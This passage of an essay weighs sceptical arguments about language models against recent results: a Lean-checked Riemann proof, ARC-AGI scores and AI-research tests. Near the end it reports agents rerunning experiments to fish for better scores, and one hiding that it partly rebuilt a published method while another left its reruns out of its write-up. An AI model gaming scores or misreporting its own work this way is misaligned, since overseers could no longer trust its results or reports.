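"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with a thought experiment about an octopus that taps the underwater cable between two islanders and learns the patterns in their messages. When the octopus takes the place of one islander, it can manage small talk. When the other islander invents a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply has followed similar messages before. But it can't build the catapult or explain what went wrong with it, and it can't help when the islander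 asks how to fend off a bear.

This is a prediction about capability, and it proved wrong for models trained on text. The weak step in the argument is the assumption that seeing only one side of a relation reveals nothing about the other. What people write depends on what is in the world, so their text contains information about it. A million descriptions of bears, traps and injuries limit what bears could be like, much as lists of moves limited what the Othello board could be like. The octopus would probably have failed because it lacked such descriptions, but Bender and Koller meant their argument to hold for any amount of data.

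A later theorem gives a more careful version of their claim. Text often contains statements that two expressions have the same value, as when a program includes a check that a function returns 8. In 2021 William Merrill and colleagues asked whether a learner with access to any number of such statements could work out which expressions mean the same. They proved that it can if each expression has the same value everywhere, but that if values depend on context, as they do for "it" or "here", there are some languages for which no program can do this. Like the limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass, this result rules out getting every case right, but it leaves open how well a model can do on the sentences people write.

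### Two replies from philosophers

In a 2023 paper on what they call the vector grounding problem, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish several meanings of grounding. A word may be tied, for example, to sensory experience, to other words, or to a particular thing in the world that it refers to. They argue that Harnad's problem is about reference, and that a language model's states can refer to things without the model having a body or a camera. On the theory they favour, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system keeps the state because it does so. A fuel gauge's needle is about the fuel because its position depends on the fuel and engineers put it there for that reason. On their account, when people reward a model for true answers, its internal states start to refer to things in a similar way. They also argue that adding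 images isn't enough by itself, since a system could match pictures to words without either being about anything.

A model's test scores would be the same whether or not the theory is right. Two copies of a model with the same weights would give the same answers even if only one had the history needed to refer to London. The training that Mollo and Millière describe changes what models can do by changing their weights, so a philosopher who rejects the theory would expect the same improvement.

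David Chalmers, in an address published the same year, asked whether thinking requires senses. The medieval philosopher Avicenna had already imagined a man created floating in a void, who sees and feels nothing but still knows that he exists. Chalmers argues that a being without senses could think about mathematics and logic, so the lack of senses doesn't prove that a language model can't think or understand. His argument rebuts a claim of impossibility but gives no reason to believe that any actual model thinks, and senses could still be a great help to thinking.

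Without contact with the world, a model is certain to fail in only one modest way. It can't know facts about particular things that no one has described. However much a model with no camera reads about cups, it can't know whether the one on your desk is chipped unless someone writes about that cup or gives the model a photograph of it.

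## Did the systems that succeeded contain what the critics said was missing?

A photograph of the cup gives the model something it lacked before. Many critics think AI has improved mostly because builders similarly added what critics had said was missing, and that people gave the language model the credit.

### A model that proposes and a program that checks

Kambhampati doubts that language models can plan by themselves, but has long said they could be a useful source of ideas. In a 2024 paper, he and his colleagues described a scheme called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model proposes a plan and separate programs check it. Some, like VAL, test whether the plan works, and others check matters of taste, such as whether the user would like it. If a check fails, the model gets a description of the fault and tries again.

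Any plan that passes is correct if the checking program has the right rules, but the model may never propose one that passes. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL, GPT-4 went from solving about a third of Blocksworld problems to solving 82%. When the names were disguised, it solved only about 10% even with this feedback, because it rarely proposed a plan worth correcting.

Suppose a model finds a correct answer with probability p on each independent try. With a perfect checker, the chance of success within N tries is

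1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a model has a 1% chance of finding the answer on each try, 300 tries will produce it at least once about 95% of the time, but if the chance is one in a billion, they almost never will. So a checker can make up for a model's unreliability, but only if the model finds the answer now and then.

### The case for hybrid systems

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, want symbolic programs to do more than check. They argue that neural networks recognise patterns well but can't guarantee that their answers obey a rule, because a network only assigns probabilities to possible outputs. They propose a hybrid system, which they call neuro-symbolic. In one example, ChatGPT uses the program Wolfram Alpha to look up the distance from Chicago to Tokyo. In another, a language model translates a puzzle into logical formulas and a separate program solves them.

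They also count AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system from 2024. A symbolic program derives everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve it, a language model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the program tries again. On 30 Olympiad problems, the symbolic program solved 14 alone and 25 with the language model's suggestions. GPT-4 alone solved none. This is good evidence for hybrids because it compares the whole system with the symbolic program alone and with a language model alone, though GPT-4 wasn't the model inside AlphaGeometry.

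In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a similar comparison from Tufts University on a small Tower of Hanoi task. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time. The best of the models that turn images and instructions into movements, a kind now popular in robotics, succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, which were new to all the systems, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the others never did. The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. Marcus concedes that the researchers built it for this one purpose, and that hybrids are "not a panacea".

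Belle and Marcus call hybrids "likely necessary" for progress. They argue that reliable answers require world models, which hybrids can provide, but this doesn't show that only hybrids can. Their definition of a hybrid is also very broad. It covers a chatbot with a code interpreter, and they consider AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, close to a hybrid because its design includes facts about geometry. If attaching almost any program to a network makes a hybrid, then most AI products are hybrids and it's hard to see what result could count against the claim.

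### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis in terms of prime numbers. If each whole number x above 1 were prime with probability 1/ln x, there would be about 78,600 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498. The hypothesis is that this gap never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted. For a million, that square root is 1,000.

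Alpöge chose the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints part of his announcement. In it, he says he was combining two ideas from a simpler problem and guided the work to a setting where the combination might also apply. After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe".

His example involves a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem in 1969. The method limits how many points of a certain kind can exist by finding a polynomial that has each of them as a root with high multiplicity, as (x − 3)² has 3 as a double root. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting multiplicity, so if N points are each roots with multiplicity at least m, N is at most d/m. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one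 highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for counting primes up to X.

Alpöge says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof depends on, so much of the detail must have come from Claude. It's hard to divide the credit between them. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) compared Alpöge to someone taking a book with the proof off a library shelf, but then agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive. According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed its human guide.

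### Checking 17.4 million lines

Alpöge published the proof without a paper to explain it, as 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and rejects any step that doesn't follow.

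The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, confirmed the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for "full confidence":

- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement.
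- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files found that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

Much of the length was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein found that it passed every check too. Alpöge had also mentioned an enormous page count for a written version, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called this a joke and that the real figure is 60,000 pages.

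Even so, nobody understands the whole argument yet. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) lists it as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results from that day. The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human can claim to understand the argument or take responsibility for it. This is a serious objection to a way of doing mathematics, but it doesn't count against the system's ability to find proofs.

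### Was it the model, the mathematician or Lean?

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" two days after the announcement, but thought people were misreading it. He argued that current AI couldn't have done it alone, because Alpöge guided the work throughout. The proof also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, whose two million lines took hundreds of people years to write. Medicine, business and robotics have no such library and no easy way to verify an answer, so the method may not work there. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which used brute force and didn't generalise to much else.

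Marcus is probably right about the guidance. How much Mathlib contributed is harder to judge, and line counts don't help, because the original proof is more than eight times as long as Mathlib and the short version is about 4% of its length. Marcus also called the proof inelegant, but he relied on the joke page count. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak too, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers everyday questions. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment" after OpenAI solved the problem in September. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him, but takes the remark as a reason to ask whether AI might soon "solve" mathematics itself.

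Aaronson's title mocks "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Bender and her co-authors used in 2021 for systems that combine words by probability without reference to meaning. Anyone who still uses the phrase has to explain how such a system helped prove this result.

Mowshowitz quotes a broader claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades. Yudkowsky thinks the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI. He and Marcus both think success depends on having a reliable test, but they disagree about how many tasks have one. A programmer can often find out within seconds whether code works, but a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment was right. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) leaves both possibilities open, including that AI could solve the hardest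 problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

### What a checker can't supply

Lean rejects invalid steps, but it doesn't identify which valid ones are useful. It would accept 17 million lines of sums like 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 3 = 6, because every line is true. Suppose a proof has 100 points at which ten steps are valid but only one leads to the goal. Lean would accept any of the ten, so someone choosing at random would find the proof about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. The useful choices had to come from Alpöge and Claude, and from the mathematics they had both learned.

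An earlier result shows the difference more clearly. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 in July to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture said that if a certain quantity calculated from the derivatives of a polynomial map is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. For example, subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). Anyone can confirm a counterexample with routine algebra, by calculating that quantity and showing that the map sends two different points to the same place, but mathematicians had failed to find one since 1939.

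For a very long proof, though, checking is essential. One of Rubinstein's checkers went through 1,484,729 definitions and results. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of no errors would be about one in three million. Aaronson notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate so far, but several without one have been withdrawn. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) says the papers OpenAI released in October contain errors serious enough for retraction.

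A certificate also covers only what is in the code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written one.

It's less certain how much Lean helped Claude find the Riemann proof. When Lean rejects a step, it shows where the argument fails, which is the kind of feedback Kambhampati's scheme provides. But Anthropic says that, for an earlier result about the same function, Claude wrote up its findings and recommended that a number theorist validate them. Two mathematicians then examined the work while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version, so the main ideas came before the formal proof.

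### Success without a checker

The Mathematical Olympiad is a cleaner test, because AI systems reached a high level there first with the proof checker Lean and then without it. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People translated the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof searched for proofs that Lean would accept, taking up to three days on some problems.

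A year later, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six problems, reaching the gold-medal standard. OpenAI said its model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet, and three former medallists graded its answers. Google said Gemini worked in ordinary language from start to finish within the same time limit, and the Olympiad's own graders marked it. Gemini was given a collection of good solutions to other problems and general advice on tackling Olympiad questions. But neither model used a proof checker during the exam, so proofs at this level don't require one.

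These proofs are only a few pages long, so they don't show that a model could do without a checker on something the size of the Riemann proof. The 2025 models were also newer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing Lean.

OpenAI's result from May 2026 is better evidence on whether AI needs human guidance. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. OpenAI's model disproved this conjecture. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, pointed out that the model used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, but thought that no human should get credit for the solution itself. According to Torres, most of the several hundred results OpenAI released in October also came from a single prompt each. So Marcus's point about Alpöge's guidance doesn't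 apply to all of AI's new mathematics. But a model working without human guidance may still have been able to run code or call a checker, so only the Olympiad results are clear evidence that a system can do without those tools.

A defender of hybrid systems can reply that the verifier is now used during training. Reinforcement learning needs something to score the model's attempts, and Kambhampati has described reasoning models as having a verifier's signal compiled into them. This may well explain why they improved. But if the trained model works without a verifier, then one may be needed to learn the skill but not to use it.

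### When does a changed system vindicate its critic?

Whether a system's success refutes a critic depends on whether the critic's claim was about the bare model or the whole system, as with the chatbot that adds by calling a calculator. The Riemann proof refutes only a claim about the whole system, and a critic who made that claim can't fairly switch afterwards to one about the bare model.

A critic can claim vindication only if they named the missing part beforehand, precisely enough that others can tell which systems have it, and said that adding it would bring success. The successful system should also fail, or do much worse, when someone removes the part. Otherwise the part may not have contributed to the success.

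Kambhampati does well by this standard. He specified a system in which a language model proposes solutions and a separate, reliable program checks them, which fairly describes how the Riemann proof became credible. But the proof does not support his view that language models do little more than retrieve, since nobody had already written it for a model to retrieve.

Marcus's record is more mixed. *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus 2024), written just after the Olympiad silver medal, predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out", though it wouldn't disappear completely. Instead, generative AI won gold the next year without Lean, and in 2026 it supplied much of the Riemann proof. Marcus was right that combining networks with symbolic programs would achieve a lot in mathematics, and he says he also predicted in 2024 that methods based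 on verification would help more there than elsewhere.

A direct test of the hybrid claim would give one model the same research problems with and without Lean, and with and without a code interpreter. Critics would have to say in advance how large a difference they expected. If the model did nearly as well without these tools, critics could no longer argue that its success came from the tools.

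## What remains of the claim that language models cannot reach general intelligence?

Language models have gained many of the abilities that critics said they would never have, but critics can still make the broader claim that these models won't reach general intelligence. A survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) found wide support for a similar view. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

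The respondents said "unlikely", which is weaker than "never", and they were asked only about scaling. Companies have since changed how they train models as well as making them bigger, so even an undisputed AGI wouldn't prove the respondents wrong. People also disagree about what would count as AGI.

### It depends what you mean

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that AGI is already here. They take general intelligence to mean competence across many areas at about a human level. They say it doesn't require perfection or a humanlike way of working, and that no single person can do everything either. They start from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. In 2025, other researchers at the University of California San Diego, where most of the group work, found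 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the group's conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent systems exist.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI". People attach expectations to AGI, such as machines that could take over most jobs, which don't follow from being good at many things. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that the case rests on benchmarks, which measure particular abilities under controlled conditions. This objection can be tested by giving models work that nobody designed as a benchmark. He also accuses people who define AGI by benchmarks of confusing ever better approximations of intelligence with intelligence itself. That distinction has no bearing on capability, since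 a good enough approximation would do everything the real thing does.

That test fits OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave models tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, Hong tested six models, including the two newest, for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard for an employee.

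Epoch AI is one small organisation, and its tasks are the kind done at a computer, which should suit language models. By OpenAI's definition, then, language models have not yet reached general intelligence. OpenAI has offered little evidence to the contrary. It reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable work, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

A third definition comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of tests. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system could pass every exam and still fall short of this if it needed far more practice than a person to learn each new subject.

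### Chollet's puzzles

The definition goes back to François Chollet, then an engineer at Google. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce that skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system picks up new skills, and published a set of puzzles to do this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help much.

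There have been three versions. The latest scores here come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026.

| Version | What it was built to test | Early score | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | finding a new rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | the same, with rules that interact | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 95.8% |
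| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | exploring a game without instructions | 0.26% (leading models at launch) | 100% |

According to Chollet's summary, quoted in Willison (2024), language models' scores on the first version of ARC-AGI rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, before OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. In June 2024 Chollet had called language models an off-ramp on the path to AGI. Six months later he wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating, and in 2025 he cut his estimate of the time left until AGI from about ten years to about five. He could fairly say that o3 wasn't the kind of model he had criticised, since reinforcement learning had taught it to reason at length, but it was still a language model.

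Scores rose faster on the second version of the ARC benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning contest entry scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the next year's winner scored 91.25% with a system that anyone can run offline.

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be a different kind of test. It is a set of small turn-based games with no rules, instructions or stated goal. A player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning and apply the lessons to harder levels. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presented it in March as a measure of the gap between following instructions and adapting to the unfamiliar. People could solve every game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in May. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month. On 2 September,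 a little over five months after the test was announced, GPT-6 scored 99.95%.

### Did the model pass, or its harness?

The highest scores depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can see on each turn. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter.

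Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the difference in scores to the software. The software does explain the difference, but not the high score itself, because the adapter contains no information about the games and no search program. It lets Astra keep using what it has already worked out, as human players do. Across settings for how hard Astra thinks, scores ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, but from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness. So most of Astra's problem seems to have been losing its earlier reasoning.

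OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should succeed using only the standard harness, which no model does yet. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with that harness and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. But both scores are large improvements on July's.

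ARC Prize had also expected people to remain more efficient than machines, even after machines could finish the games. It measured efficiency by counting actions, and its human baseline was the median among people who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra beat that baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. It built a working model of an unfamiliar game by playing it, writing itself notes in an improvised shorthand that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next.

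Astra was expensive by other measures. Each adapter run cost about $17,000 to $23,000. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, and estimates that the electricity to run a brain for that long would cost 0.6 cents.

None of this proves that Astra is an AGI, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that it does. The games are small, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize said at the launch that solving the test wouldn't prove AGI, so it hasn't changed its standard in response to Astra's result. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for the test, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a model that solved ARC-AGI-3 might not be an AGI, but that as long as no model could, you could be confident that there wasn't one. After Astra's result, the test can no longer serve as evidence that AGI doesn't exist.

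### Learning from less

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, and most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought existing methods would keep improving for a while and then stall. His claim was limited to current training, because he also expected somebody to build a system that learns like a person within 5 to 20 years.

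Next-token prediction itself may not be the obstacle, since it can evidently teach a network quite a lot from very little data, at least in a narrow domain. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small autoregressive transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data contained no text, only about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles. The model solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, far more than the 5% Chollet reported for GPT-4o, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

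There is similar evidence for language. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by adolescence. On the contest's language tests, the first winners beat some models trained on trillions of words. The winners learned by filling in hidden words rather than by predicting the next one. But nobody has trained a model on only 100 million words that can write software or prove theorems, and doing so would be the clearest refutation of Sutskever's point.

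It's less clear that his point limits what models can do. A model that needs a thousand times as much practice as a person can still become excellent wherever that much practice is available, as it is in programming and mathematics. The argument is stronger for skills with scarce data, such as the habits of one particular office, and under ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which includes learning efficiently.

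### Learning on the job

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks language models are a dead end. In an interview in September 2025, he argued that a model trained on text learns what a person would say, while an animal predicts what will happen and finds out when it's wrong. He also said that models have no real goals and don't learn from what happens once they are in use.

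The first part of this objection is about next-token prediction and applies only to pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a program that crashes earns the model a lower score, so the model learns from the consequences of its output rather than by imitating people. The last part is about current training more generally. Companies normally fix a model's weights before releasing it, so anything it learns from a user's corrections has to fit in its context window.

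Epoch AI tested how much this matters by having models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that the models learned from experience. They showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and scored far below expert humans. Epoch AI reported in an October update that GPT-6 Astra had got a perfect score in more than half its attempts, but it did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Finding the card was clever, but it doesn't show that Astra gets better with practice.

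This is hard to reconcile with ARC-AGI-3, where Astra learned each game as it went along. Perhaps the difference is that an ARC game has a few fixed rules, and a player who has worked them out is nearly finished, whereas a long board game gives less clear feedback about which decisions were bad. Models do improve at such games from one release to the next. Epoch AI reports that leading models could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire months earlier, but now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This progress came from new models, however, so it doesn't address Sutton's complaint, which is about progress within a single model.

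A released model would answer his objection if it played its thirtieth game much better than its first and kept improving until it reached expert level, whether by updating its weights or by keeping very good notes.

### Housework and driving

LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that a ten-year-old can clear the table and load the dishwasher without being shown how, while no household robot can match them. He takes this as evidence that AI systems should learn a world model from sensory data. Whether it counts against language models reaching general intelligence again depends on the definition. It doesn't affect the claim by Chen and colleagues, which concerns cognitive abilities, but it matters if the definition is based on economically valuable work, because much of that work involves moving things.

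The comparison with the teenager is a bit unfair, because she has spent sixteen years learning how objects move and how other people behave, much of it as a passenger. A fairer comparison would be with a machine that gets 20 hours of driving after a lot of general training. Waymo's taxis carry passengers without a driver in several American cities, which refutes any claim that machines can't drive. But they don't refute LeCun's point about speed of learning, because the company needed millions of miles of driving to get there, along with laser sensors and detailed maps.

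Robots have made some progress on housework. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. To build the robot's control system, π0.5, the company took a model trained on images and text and trained it further on robot data, including about 400 hours from mobile robots. The robot was slow and made mistakes that a ten-year-old wouldn't. Still, starting from a language model evidently didn't prevent π0.5 from learning to act.

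This argument is strong against text as the only source of data, but it hardly applies to next-token prediction, which can produce motor commands as well as words. A robot that could do the chores in an unfamiliar house after a few demonstrations would refute it, as would a general-purpose model that passed an ordinary driving test after 20 hours of driving practice.

### Inventing a new method

Chollet's foundation plans to follow ARC-AGI-3 with a fourth version in early 2027, aimed at what it calls the "invention gap". Epoch AI has already tried to measure something similar in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper it has never seen. That recent paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6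 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, or 15% after accounting for how much its method slowed training. Even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up didn't mention its own.

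The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so carrying out the idea was hard, as well as having it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness using a different method. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

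These results deserve some weight, but Epoch AI's test is harder than it looks. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and probably few capable researchers would have come up with something as good given the same 3,000 hours and starting point, though nobody knows how many. The test also covers only one invention, which is a very small sample.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks, so the model can produce new ideas, at least in mathematics. But machine learning lacks the reliable checks that mathematics has. An experiment takes hours of computing and gives a noisy result, and the model has to judge which results to believe. The post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* attributes the agents' failures to a lack of creativity and judgment, and leaves open how quickly better training and software could fix that.

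That makes this an argument about current training. It would fail if models matched the human gain, with honest write-ups, on a good number of papers written after their training data ends. Each test would need new papers, since Astra and Fable 5.1 have shown how quickly such tests become outdated.

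## Do today's arguments differ in kind from the earlier ones?

A batch of new papers could refute the claim that models can't invent research methods, whereas Dreyfus's 1965 forecast covered every digital computer. If today's critics mostly make narrow, testable claims, the failure of older, broader ones may be weak evidence against them.

### What has changed since Dreyfus

Many of today's critics, including LeCun, Kambhampati and Sutskever, build AI systems themselves. LeCun, Marcus and Sutskever all think machines will eventually match human intelligence. They object to one design or one way of training, and LeCun and Marcus each say what should replace it. Chollet published a test in advance and revised his forecast when a model did well on it.

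Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they involve:

- No computer could do the task.
- A computer could do it, but only in an impossibly long time.
- A network could contain the necessary mechanism but couldn't learn it from a feasible amount of data.
- A network of this design couldn't contain the mechanism at all.
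- The task isn't a matter of computation.

He finds that a surprising number of the arguments are about what a network can learn. LeCun's argument about world models is an example, because a large enough network could contain a world model and the dispute is about whether it can learn one from text. These arguments differ from Dreyfus's because researchers can test them by training a network and examining its internal workings, as they did with a network trained on Othello games.

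However, the finding partly reflects Guerzhoy's method. When a critic says that models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy assumes by default that the critic means models can't learn it, because large networks can approximate almost any function. His sorting may therefore reflect what critics can reasonably defend more than what they meant.

Some recent arguments are also as broad as anything from the 1960s. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that no machine will ever have general intelligence. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a proof that no feasible method can learn to behave like a person. The table compares both with the narrower arguments.

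| Argument | Target | Basis for "C requires M" | Another route named? | Test given in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel (1960) | every translation program | introspection: how readers understand "pen" | not to full automation | yes, one sentence |
| Dreyfus (1965) | digital computers | introspection: how people play chess and use language | only a machine more like the brain | partly, a verdict on each of four areas |
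| Minsky and Papert (1969) | perceptrons | theorem for one layer, intuition for more | symbolic programs | yes, parity and connectedness |
| Bender and Koller (2020) | models trained only on text | thought experiment and a definition of meaning | data that connects words to things | yes, sums and a bear |
| Kambhampati | language models working alone | experiment: renamed problems | a model with a verifier | yes, PlanBench |
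| LeCun on errors | autoregressive models | formula with two doubtful assumptions | world models | partly, but no error rate or length |
| van Rooij and colleagues | anything that learns from human behaviour | theorem | no | no |
| Landgrebe and Smith | all machines | theory of complex systems, without a theorem | no | partly, but no pass mark |

It is more useful to sort these arguments by how sweeping they are than by age, because the older critics did several of the things that seem to set today's apart. Bar-Hillel worked in the field he criticised, and anyone could test a new program on his sentence. Minsky and Papert built AI systems, criticised one design and said exactly which tasks it would fail. In these respects all three are closer to Kambhampati than to Dreyfus. Landgrebe and Smith are closer to Dreyfus, though he, unlike them, left room for a different sort of computer.

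The basis for "C requires M" has changed least. LeCun still argues from how babies learn and how teenagers learn to drive, and Marcus from people's mental models of the world. Critics now run many more experiments, but most test whether a model has M, not whether the task needs it. Kambhampati's renaming test addresses both questions a little, because it removed the familiar wording that weaker models depended on.

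### A bet that ruins almost everyone

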